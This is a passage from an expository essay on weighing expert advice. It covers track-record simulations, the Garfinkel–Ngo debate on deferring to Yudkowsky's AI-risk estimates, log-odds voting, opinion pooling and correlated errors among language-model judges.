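One reply is to look harder for tests of expertise that outsiders can use. A moral philosopher's case for a policy may depend on claims about its effects, which outsiders can eventually check, so Goldman's exoteric statements are useful here too. By Nguyen's definition, a subject with a good enough test was never an island, so this reply reduces the number of subjects counted as islands but doesn't help people judge expertise in those that remain. Checking effects may also test the wrong skill, because a philosopher can be right about all the effects of a policy and still judge badly which of them matter.

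### When experts choose their own advisers

Goldman and Nguyen both treat track records as good evidence, but hard to get or interpret. In *Track Records*, Huang uses a computer simulation to show that a community can go wrong even when everyone has complete and accurate records.

The simulated scientists all try to estimate how often the same coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and each of them tosses the coin once per round. A scientist's new probabilities are a mixture:

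new probabilities = c × (own view after the toss) + (1 − c) × (average view of the chosen informants).

The number *c* is drawn at random for each scientist. Someone with c = 1 ignores everyone else, and someone with c = 0 only listens to others. Each scientist also makes random errors in interpreting the evidence, and some make larger errors than others. The informants are the scientists with the best records so far, measured by the average Brier score of their predictions for each next toss. The group consulted ranges from the top 5% to the top half of the community.

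Huang compares this with a baseline in which the scientists rate each other by the same records but form their opinions alone. In the baseline, the scientists with the highest standing soon tend to be those with the most accurate beliefs. When scientists also learn from the top performers, their beliefs are less accurate on average, and standing is a much poorer guide to accuracy. These results are averages over 600 runs of 100 rounds each.

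Early on, a few lucky predictions are enough to put someone at the top, and others then move toward that person's opinion. By the time the records are long enough to be informative, the scientists' opinions are so similar that the records hardly distinguish them. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, it takes about 165 tosses to have an 80% chance of detecting that a forecaster who says 70% is better than one who says 90%. If the second forecaster says 72%, it takes about 16,500.

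Huang tried two remedies. In one, the scientists waited until the 51st round before consulting anyone, which greatly improved their accuracy. When they began to consult each other, standing matched accuracy as closely as in the baseline, but the match weakened as their opinions converged. In the other, half of the scientists chose their informants at random. This helped less, because they sometimes listened to people with poor records. It is also hard to arrange, since each scientist does better by consulting the best performers and leaving the random choices to others. Waiting also has drawbacks when experiments are expensive or a decision is urgent.

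Some features of the model make the problem worse than it needs to be. The scientists share their conclusions but not their tosses. Thirty scientists who pooled their data would have 3,000 tosses after 100 rounds, although they might still misinterpret them. The scientists in the model also can't change how many people they consult. In a similar model by Bruner and Holman, agents slowly learn whom and how many to consult, and the most reliable agents end up collecting evidence while the others listen to them. Huang suggests that real science lies somewhere between the two models, and offers psychology's replication crisis, in which researchers couldn't reproduce many published findings, as a possible but imperfect parallel.

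Records worked well in the simulation's baseline, so the simulation doesn't justify ignoring them. But it gives the grower a reason to prefer predictions that experts made before hearing from the leading figures in their field, and to be wary of a reputation that rests on a few early successes.

### Past forecasts or the quality of reasons

A public argument from 2022 shows how people use an incomplete track record to decide whom to believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise concerns about catastrophic risks from AI, had begun to write that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022) argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give his estimate no more weight than any other smart person's who had spent a long time on the subject.

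Garfinkel based this on six examples. Two were predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would probably build an AI that surpassed humans around 2008 or 2010. A third example was his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which he expected a small group with little computing power to have an insight that would lead very suddenly to superhuman AI. The others were arguments that Garfinkel considered weaker than Yudkowsky had believed, and Yudkowsky's apparent failure to acknowledge this record.

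Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post.

The main objection came from Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. He agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but thought Garfinkel had drawn the wrong conclusion. Ngo wrote that developing a new field is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, most other people had no such failures only because they had made no big claims. He thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done better than almost anyone on this measure, since many people had come to share his general view. He also warned that Garfinkel's method would reward people who say little or mostly repeat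 the consensus, so everyone would end up deferring to people who were themselves deferring.

Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without their probability estimates deserving unusual weight. The first person to take a theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have thought about their subject for longer, but they may be attached to their theory, and some were early because they were too confident.

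Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented under the post that some decisions depend heavily on the probability. For example, preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity only matters if AI doesn't wipe out humanity anyway. Shah took Yudkowsky's probability of an AI catastrophe to be something like 99.99%, which would make such work 10,000 times less valuable. Shah's own figure was below 50%, which would reduce the work's value by less than half.

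Ngo answered that it makes no sense to adopt one of a person's estimates without considering the rest. Someone who adopts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also consider his apparent view that more money for AI safety would achieve very little. Ngo would first correct for the overconfidence, then give the whole resulting worldview considerable weight. He imagined an organisation whose value depends on claims that Yudkowsky thinks are 90% likely and Ngo thinks are 10% likely. Halving Yudkowsky's figure and giving it 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205, about twice Ngo's own estimate, whereas full deference to Yudkowsky would multiply it by nine. *Making Decisions Using Multiple Worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) developed this into a proposal to defer to people's advice about what to do rather than to their probabilities.

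After the discussion, Garfinkel, who posts under the name bmg, conceded that he had not supported his main claim. He had presented evidence of overconfidence without weighing it against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject, and had not explained how he chose his examples, one of which he thought he might drop. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers.

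The two sides were partly answering different questions. Ngo's approach of looking for people whose ideas have proved important can help a reader choose which arguments to study. But originality doesn't make someone's numbers accurate, so a reader who needs a probability has better reason to follow Garfinkel. Ngo's correction for overconfidence also requires estimating how overconfident the person is from their past predictions. A novice can't judge the person's reasons instead of this record, since most of those reasons are esoteric to her.

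But six failures that a critic selected aren't enough to make the estimate, because they don't show how many predictions succeeded or how other people did on the same questions. A fairer comparison would include everyone's predictions. In the 2008 debate, Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, and Garfinkel thinks that emphasis fits later progress better. But Hanson also praised Cyc, an AI project that Garfinkel now regards as a clear dead end.

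## Turning trust into precedence or weights

Once the grower has rated her advisers, she needs a rule for the nights when they disagree. The simplest is to follow the highest-ranked adviser who has an answer. This precedence rule requires only a ranking of the advisers, not estimates of their accuracy, and it works even when their answers can't be averaged.

Gatterbauer and Suciu (2010), in *Data Conflict Resolution Using Trust Mappings*, describe a database for archaeologists who disagree about the Indus script, an undeciphered writing system from what is now Pakistan and north-western India. Bob thinks one sign began as a picture of a fish, and Charlie thinks it was a knot. Alice has no view of her own, but she has given Bob a priority of 100 and Charlie 50, so the database shows her "fish". The numbers only set an order, so Alice doesn't necessarily trust Bob twice as much as Charlie.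 For another sign, she keeps her own answer, a ship's hull, although Bob says cow and Charlie says jar.

### When people trust each other in a circle

Precedence is harder to apply when people adopt one another's answers. Suppose Alice has no view on the second sign either, and Bob, who trusts her, has none yet. Charlie enters "jar", Alice adopts it from him, and Bob adopts it from her. Then Bob studies the sign and enters "cow". In some earlier systems, Alice would still see "jar" because she already had an answer, even though she trusts Bob more than Charlie. If Bob had entered his answer first, she would have seen "cow".

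Mistakes can also be hard to withdraw. If Bob never studies the sign and Charlie changes his answer to "cow", Alice and Bob may each keep "jar" because the other believes it.

Gatterbauer and Suciu avoid both problems by accepting only "stable" sets of beliefs. A set is stable if each belief can be traced back to someone who holds it independently, and nobody along the way has a more trusted source who disagrees. This rules out the abandoned "jar", but it doesn't always leave a single answer. Suppose two people trust each other most, and each also has a less trusted outside source. If one source says "fish" and the other says "knot", it would be stable for the pair to both believe "fish" or both believe "knot".

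In such cases, Gatterbauer and Suciu's method lists both answers as possible and neither as certain. Its computing time grows at most with the square of the network's size, whereas a general-purpose logic solver became impractical on networks of more than about 150 nodes. No algorithm can settle this dispute from the ranking, because the two people have given each other precedence and all their evidence comes from outside sources who disagree.

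### Ranked experts with gaps in their knowledge

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann (2003), in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, apply precedence to experts who each know only part of the answer. In their example, a robot on a spacecraft stops getting confirmation that Earth is receiving its data. If the feedback system has failed, the robot should keep sending. If the system that retrieves the data is overloaded, it should stop. Three people on Earth give their opinions:

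- A technician knows that the feedback system has crashed, but not whether there is an overload.
- A manager with outdated information thinks that the feedback system is working and that overloads never happen.
- The programmer of the feedback system thinks her code can't fail, so there must be an overload.

The robot's contact on Earth ranks the technician first, the manager second and the programmer third. The technician's answer about the crash overrides the other two. She has no opinion about an overload, so the lower-ranked experts decide that part. The robot learns that the feedback system has crashed and that it needn't worry about an overload, both of which are true in the example.

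Filling gaps this way is risky, since the manager and the programmer were both wrong about the feedback system. The best expert may also have no opinion because the evidence is too weak to support one, and then a less reliable person's confidence is no reason to believe them. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann accept that filling the gap is sometimes unwise, but they often prefer a provisional answer to none.

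If experts of equal rank disagree, the method records a conflict rather than no opinion. For example, a passer-by's recommendation can reasonably settle which of two films a group of friends should watch if none of them cares, but it shouldn't if they are already divided.

Advisers also need to say where they got each claim. Suppose one agency relies on a middling source, and another relies on an excellent source and a poor one. The second agency should take precedence wherever its excellent source covers the question, and the first should take precedence where only the poor source does. No ranking of the two agencies can produce this result, so the grower needs to know which source each claim came from.

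Under precedence, the top expert prevails no matter how many people disagree. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann add voting among equals, so in their example a large majority can persuade a robot to dodge an asteroid. But people of lower rank still can't outvote someone above them, however many there are. Whether they should be able to depends on how accurate everyone is, which a ranking doesn't show.

### Weighting votes by log-odds

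Bayes' rule turns accuracies into vote weights. Suppose an adviser with accuracy *p* is equally reliable on frosty and mild nights. If frost is coming, she predicts it with probability p, and if it isn't, she predicts it with probability 1 − p. Her prediction of frost therefore multiplies the odds of frost by p/(1 − p), and a prediction of no frost divides them by the same number. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, the grower can multiply the odds by one such factor after another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

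ln(odds of frost) = ln(prior odds) + total weight for frost − total weight for no frost,

where each adviser's weight is

w = ln(p/(1 − p)).

If frost and no frost are equally likely beforehand, the prior term is zero and the grower should choose the side with the larger total weight. An adviser's weight is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.41 at 60%, 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. An adviser with a perfect record would get infinite weight, which is another reason to pull scores from short records toward the average.

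Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no rule is right more often than the log-odds rule under these assumptions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. For any set of votes, either the people who said yes are right and the rest are wrong, or the reverse. Every rule has to select one of these possibilities, and the log-odds rule always selects the more probable one.

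A base rate works like an extra vote. If frost comes on one night in ten, the prior term is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, so it counts as much as a 90% accurate adviser who predicts "no frost" every night. The grower would need more than one 90% accurate adviser predicting frost before she expected it.

Someone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, which in effect reverses their answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, recommend ignoring such people instead. A dishonest adviser who knew that the grower reversed his answers could mislead her by telling the truth.

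### One expert against three others

Suppose the grower has an expert who is right 90% of the time and three other advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The expert gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.85 each.

| Who disagrees with the expert | Weight on the expert's side | Weight against | Chance the expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.74 | 0 | 99% |
| One adviser | 3.89 | 0.85 | 95% |
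| Two advisers | 3.04 | 1.69 | 79% |
| All three | 2.20 | 2.54 | 41% |

Two opponents lose to the expert, even if the third adviser abstains. Three opponents win, and they are right with probability 59%:

0.1 × 0.7³ / (0.1 × 0.7³ + 0.9 × 0.3³) = 0.0343 / 0.0586 ≈ 0.59.

All three oppose the expert on only about 6% of nights, so the weighted vote seldom differs from precedence. The weighted vote is right 91% of the time, compared with 90% for following the expert. An equal vote with ties broken by a coin toss is right only 85% of the time. If the expert breaks the ties instead, the equal vote also reaches 91%, because it then always gives the same result as the weighted vote.

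The expert's log-odds weight is 2.6 times an ordinary adviser's, but any ratio between one and three would lead to the same choices. The grower still needs the exact weights to know how likely frost is, since even a 41% chance may justify running the heaters.

### When the expert should decide alone

Precedence is the best rule for a yes-or-no question when the expert's weight is greater than everyone else's combined:

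w(expert) > sum of the other weights.

If an expert's weight exceeds the combined weight of the other sources, they can't outvote the expert even if they all disagree. In an example from Bai and colleagues, one source is right 90% of the time and two are each right 60% of the time. The best source has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 0.81, so the best source always decides and the vote is right 90% of the time.

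The expert has to be further ahead as the group grows. This table gives the accuracy above which the expert should always prevail, if both answers are equally likely beforehand:

| Number of other advisers | Others right 60% of the time | Others right 70% | Others right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 84.5% | 94.1% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 92.7% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 99.98% | 99.9999% |

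Few experts are accurate enough to overrule ten independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence, so the expert can be less accurate than the table requires and still overrule them.

A full ranking, in which each person overrules everyone below, is even more demanding. If the lowest of five advisers is right 60% of the time, the others must be right more than about 60%, 69%, 84% and 96% of the time. But if the grower knows only who is better than whom, she can't calculate weights. Precedence is then a reasonable choice for a small group with one clear leader, and for questions the others know very little about.

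The result can change when a question has more than two possible answers. If there are four options and everyone's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong ones, an adviser's vote for an option multiplies its odds against any other by 3p/(1 − p). The expert's weight rises to ln 27 = 3.30 and each ordinary adviser's to ln 7 = 1.95, so two ordinary advisers who choose the same answer now outweigh the expert by 3.89 to 3.30. Their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be with two options because advisers who are wrong seldom choose the same answer by chance, unless one wrong answer is especially tempting.

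### Averaging probabilities

Votes leave out how sure each adviser is tonight. Suppose instead that the expert gives a 90% probability of frost and another adviser gives 40%. The grower assigns the expert a weight of 0.7 and the other adviser 0.3. These weights sum to one and apply to the stated probabilities, so they are not log-odds weights.

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

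0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

The logarithmic pool is a weighted average of the log-odds:

0.7 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 1.42,

which corresponds to odds of 4.12 to 1, or a probability of about 80%. It is closer to the expert's figure because 90% is further from even odds than 40% is. Statisticians also call this method geometric pooling, since it multiplies powers of the probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one.

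The gap can be much larger for rare events. If the expert puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the other adviser puts it at 10%, the linear pool gives 3.1% and the logarithmic pool gives 0.4%. Both pools use the same weights, so someone who publishes only the weights leaves out the choice of pool, which here changes the answer nearly eightfold.

Each pool has a property that the other lacks. Suppose the grower asks about hard and light frost separately. The expert gives 10% for hard frost, 80% for light frost and 10% for none. The other adviser gives 30%, 10% and 60%. She can pool the three probabilities and then add those for hard and light frost, or pool each adviser's total for frost.

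Then clouds appear, which both advisers consider four times as likely on a mild night as on a frosty one. The grower can update the pooled probability, or she can ask each adviser to update first and then pool the new probabilities herself.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the total chance of frost | 75% | 80% |
| Pool hard and light frost separately, then add | 75% | 77% |
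| Pool, then update on the clouds | 43% | 51% |
| Update on the clouds, then pool | 53% | 51% |

The linear pool gives the same answer however she divides the outcomes, but its answer depends on whether she updates before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whenever she updates, which statisticians call being "externally Bayesian", but its answer depends on how she divides the outcomes. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula that combines several experts' opinions has both properties. Copying a single expert does have both, which is a small point in favour of precedence. The statistician Dennis Lindley, among others, doubted that this matters much, since a group's pooled opinion needn't behave like one person's beliefs.

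One adviser can also veto an outcome in the logarithmic pool. If anyone with positive weight gives frost a probability of zero, the pooled probability is zero, even if the expert says 90%. The linear pool would still give 63%.

### Different experts for different outcomes

It seems natural to give each expert more weight on the outcomes they know best, but this can produce impossible results. Suppose the grower's trees died from exactly one cause. An expert on fungi gives 60% for fungus, 30% for cold and 10% for something else. An expert on cold damage gives 20%, 70% and 10%. If the grower gives each of them 80% of the weight on their own subject, she gets

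- fungus: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%
- cold: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%

and the two add up to 114%. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that linear pooling needs the same weights for every event to guarantee valid probabilities.

The grower could pool the chance of fungus first, then pool the chance of cold damage assuming it wasn't fungus. The probabilities would then sum to 100%, but they would depend on the order. Fungus would get 52% if she started with fungus and 31% if she started with cold. Dividing a dispute by expertise works well when the experts answer separate questions, but these two experts offer competing explanations for the same deaths.

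### Shared evidence and separate evidence

Dietrich and List think linear pooling can be a fair way to represent a group's opinions but isn't the best way to combine the evidence behind them. They recommend geometric pooling when people have the same information and multiplicative pooling when each has private information.

Suppose a grower thinks frost is as likely as not, and then two advisers each put the chance at 90%. If both advisers read the same weather map, she has no reason to go above 90%, and either kind of averaging gives that figure. But if one used a map and the other used independent measurements from the orchard, she has two separate reasons to expect frost. Each adviser's odds are 9 to 1, and multiplying them gives 81 to 1, or nearly 99%.

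Multiplicative pooling has to account for what everyone believed at the start. If frost comes on one night in ten and two advisers with separate evidence have each raised the probability to 50%, each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by nine. Together, their evidence raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, so the grower should be 90% confident of frost, although neither adviser is above 50%. Averaging their probabilities would give 50%.

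The log-odds vote is also multiplicative. It treats a "yes" from someone who is 90% accurate as a 90% probability based on separate evidence. This is why the weights in a vote accumulate with each voter, while those in a pool must total one. The grower should ask her advisers what evidence they used before she chooses a formula. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single pooling method suits every purpose.

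### Agents who weight one another

So far, the grower has set the weights herself. *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) examines a model in which the members of a group weight one another. The statistician Morris DeGroot published the model in 1974 as a way of reaching consensus, and the philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner later defended it as a rational way to do so.

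Suppose the grower and a neighbour estimate what share of the blossom last night's frost killed. The grower says 30% and the neighbour says 90%. She gives her own estimate a weight of 0.6 and his 0.4. He gives hers 0.2 and his own 0.8. Each replaces their estimate with their weighted average of the two, and they repeat this with the same weights.

| Round | Grower (0.6, 0.4) | Neighbour (0.2, 0.8) |
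|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | 54% | 78% |
| 2 | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 71.3% |
| In the end | 70% | 70% |

The gap shrinks by 60% each round. In matrix form, the weights are the rows of a matrix W, the opinions are a vector v, and the estimates after *k* rounds are Wᵏv. As k grows, both rows of Wᵏ approach (1/3, 2/3), so the consensus is

1/3 × 30% + 2/3 × 90% = 70%.

With two people, the grower's final share is the weight the other person gives her divided by the sum of the weights they give each other: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. Larger groups also converge under fairly weak conditions.

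Lehrer argued that people who accept this setup have to accept the consensus. Refusing to average amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero, which he considered dogmatic. Martini and colleagues reply that this applies only to people who have already agreed to settle the matter by averaging. A person can respect someone's opinion, take it into account once and still disagree.

They also find no clear meaning for the weights. If a weight of 0.4 is the share of a vote that the grower is willing to give her neighbour, it is unclear why she should take a linear average instead of a geometric one, for example. She could answer this if the weights came from a record of past errors. Suppose her estimates typically miss by 20 percentage points and his by 40, independently and without bias. The best linear weights are then inversely proportional to the squared error, or 0.8 for her and 0.2 for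 him, which gives a combined estimate of 42%.

That average has a typical error of 18 points. The consensus weights of 1/3 and 2/3 have a typical error of 27 points, so the grower would have done better to ignore her neighbour. If both knew these error rates, they would use the same weights and agree after one round. They need further rounds only because they disagree about who is the better judge, and averaging doesn't show which of them is right about that.

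Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, gives the weights another meaning. Under certain assumptions, linear pooling is the same as a Bayesian update on other people's opinions, and the weights measure how well those opinions track the truth. The assumptions matter because, when everyone starts from the same prior, linear pooling with positive weights matches Bayes' rule only in trivial cases, according to a proof cited in *Support for Geometric Pooling* (2020).

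Even with meaningful weights, repeating the average is hard to justify. After the first round, the grower has taken her neighbour's estimate into account. When he moves from 90% to 78%, she learns how much he respects her opinion, but nothing new about the blossom. Martini and colleagues object that further rounds count the same evidence again. Repeated averaging also gives more influence to whoever puts more weight on their own estimate. If the grower raised the weight on her own estimate from 0.6 to 0.9, the consensus would fall from 70% to 50%, even though neither of them had examined any more trees.

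Lehrer and Wagner also allow each round to use different weights. The first set could represent knowledge of blossom, the second skill at recognising people who have that knowledge, and so on. The second set makes some sense, because a person who knows little about blossom may still know whom to ask. But Martini and colleagues doubt that anyone can rate others at much higher levels. They also think those ratings should count for less as they become less reliable, which the model doesn't provide for.

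They think the model works better for disagreements that have no factual answer, such as where a group of friends should eat. The weights can then represent how much each person cares about the others' wishes. Another round also makes sense, because the friends still want to agree, and someone who barely moves may be showing how strongly she feels. The council deciding how much to spend on preventing a death could use the model this way. But a member who gave no weight to anyone else would pull the whole council to his own figure if the others gave him some weight, and his weights would look the same whether he had a strong conviction or was refusing to listen.

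## When trusted agents make the same mistakes

Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time can outvote an expert who is right 90% of the time. Under log-odds weights they should, as long as they err independently. But suppose the grower finds out that all three repeat the forecast in the same newspaper. She then has only two opinions to compare, the expert's and the newspaper's. When they conflict, the chance that the expert is right is

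0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%,

compared with 41% if the three had worked separately.

If she doesn't know about the newspaper, weighting makes her much less accurate. The three always vote together and outweigh the expert, so in effect she follows the newspaper every night. She is right 70% of the time, but would be right 90% of the time if she listened only to the expert.

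Much less copying is enough to change the best choice. Suppose the three copy the newspaper on some nights and work independently on the rest, and are right 70% of the time either way.

| Share of nights on which they copy | Chance the expert is right when all three disagree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 100% | 79% |

If the three copy on just one night in twenty, the grower has no reason to prefer them to the expert, assuming the expert doesn't read the newspaper too. In this example, the share in the left-hand column is also the correlation between any two of the advisers' errors, usually written *r*. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong on the same nights.

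### Agreement between people who are right

Two independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of nights, almost always because both are right. Here they are beside two equally accurate advisers who tend to go wrong together:

| Out of 1,000 nights | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
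| Agreement rate | 82% | 90% |
| Right when they agree | 98.8% | 94.4% |

The agreement rate rises by only eight points, but joint mistakes become five times as common. To calculate the correlation, the grower subtracts the rate of joint mistakes that independence predicts from the actual rate, then divides by the largest difference possible: (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.44. She needs to know the right answers to do this. From the 90% agreement rate alone, she could just as well conclude that she has two independent advisers who are each right about 95% of the time.

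Numerical estimates have the same ambiguity. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages it had sold each year. The correlation between two people's estimates averaged 0.60. Other studies found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Good estimates resemble each other because they are all close to the truth, so they can be highly correlated even when their errors are independent. For example, if forecasters' independent errors have a quarter of the variance of the quantity they are forecasting, their forecasts have a correlation of 0.8. To interpret such a figure, one has to know whether it describes the estimates or the errors.

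### How many independent agents a group is worth

A group whose members share errors gives as much information as a smaller group whose members don't. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much smaller. Suppose *k* advisers estimate tonight's low temperature. Each adviser's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The error of their average then has variance

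σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With *n* independent advisers, it would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is the effective number of agents. As *k* grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
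| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between advisers' errors is 0.4, a hundred advisers are worth about two and a half independent ones, and the first five account for most of that. Clemen and Winkler describe such limits as "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) also calls it surprising how little an additional correlated expert usually contributes.

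The formula is exact for a simple average of equally good, equally correlated estimates. Votes behave similarly but need a different calculation. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assume that an agent gets a yes-or-no question wrong when a hidden score falls below some threshold. Part of the score is the same for every agent, for instance because some questions are misleading for everyone. Even with infinitely many agents and the best possible way of combining them, the error rate can't fall below

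Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where α is each agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among 12 language models answering medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues estimated an average ρ of 0.55. If every agent were right 80% of the time, that correlation would leave an error rate of about 13% however many agents voted.

If *n* agents' estimates are all too high by *b*, apart from independent random errors with variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is b² + σ²/n, and adding agents shrinks only the second term. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, measured this with Fermi problems, which call for a rough estimate of a quantity nobody has looked up. They asked small language models each question up to 30 times and averaged each model's answers. About 87% of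 the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from biases that a model repeated in all its answers to a question. Single answers were within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 33.4% for averages of 30 answers. Some reference answers were implausible, so the models' real biases may have been smaller.

### Copies that look like experts

Dependence also distorts the ratings that the weights are based on. Suppose the grower has no temperature records and estimates her three advisers' accuracy from how often they agree. Two copy the same newspaper and are right 70% of the time. The third, an independent expert, is right 90% of the time. The copiers agree with each other every night and with the expert on 66% of nights.

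Doubling these rates and subtracting one gives 1, 0.32 and 0.32. The formula for a copier's edge over a coin toss then gives

(copier's edge)² = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1,

so the grower rates both copiers as 100% accurate. The expert's edge comes out as 0.32 / 1 = 0.32, an accuracy of 66%. With log-odds weights, the copiers would get infinite weight and she would never listen to the expert again. Less extreme copying causes the same reversal, because the method rates the two weaker advisers above the expert as soon as the correlation between their errors exceeds about 0.19.

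If she tested the advisers on past questions with known answers, she would correctly score them at 70%, 70% and 90%. But the scores don't show the copying, so she would still count the newspaper twice if she used them directly as weights. She also has to check whether the advisers were wrong on the same nights.

### Why agents err together

Broomell and Budescu quote Peter Morris's 1986 list of reasons why experts' judgments are correlated. Experts in a field mostly have the same data, learned similar methods from similar teachers, and hear each other's opinions in reports and open discussion. Similar causes apply to language models. They learn from much of the same public text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's answers.

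Experts can hold similar opinions without sharing any of this. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, experts form opinions by weighting clues, such as medical test results. Two doctors who rely on different tests will still reach similar opinions if the tests tend to give similar results. In the model, this correlation between clues has the most influence on how closely experts agree. Random error in the experts' judgement lowers the correlation between their opinions, so an adviser may look independent only because he is careless.

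Sometimes the shared cause is just that a question is hard. Suppose half of all nights are easy, with every adviser right 98% of the time, and half are hard, with every adviser right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent on each night, but the correlation over all nights is 0.22 because most mistakes happen on the hard ones. A unanimous forecast still deserves less trust on a hard night, but this correlation is no reason to suspect copying, and replacing one adviser with a similar one wouldn't help.

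### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others, and some combine several such judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine judges from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In the main test, the judges classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority answer from 100 people.

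The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, although fewer than one such failure would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51 items, they all chose the same wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges.

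Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on choosing the more plausible of two explanations (AlphaNLI), and on choosing the better of two AI responses (RewardBench). The effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5.

| Share right | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
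| Dawid-Skene weights, no known answers | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from known answers | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Reweighting the judges in ways that ignored their correlations closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges. Weights that took the correlations into account closed 21% of it on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much either. The average correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer,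 the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Rozza and colleagues, in which weighting nine small models gained 5.5 points. I think the results differ because Rozza's models varied more in skill. Their accuracy ranged from near-guessing to 75%, so weighting could remove the influence of the bad ones. Kohli's judges all had accuracies between 64% and 72% on the main test, so there was little difference in skill for weighting to correct. Weighting also can't recover information that none of the agents has.

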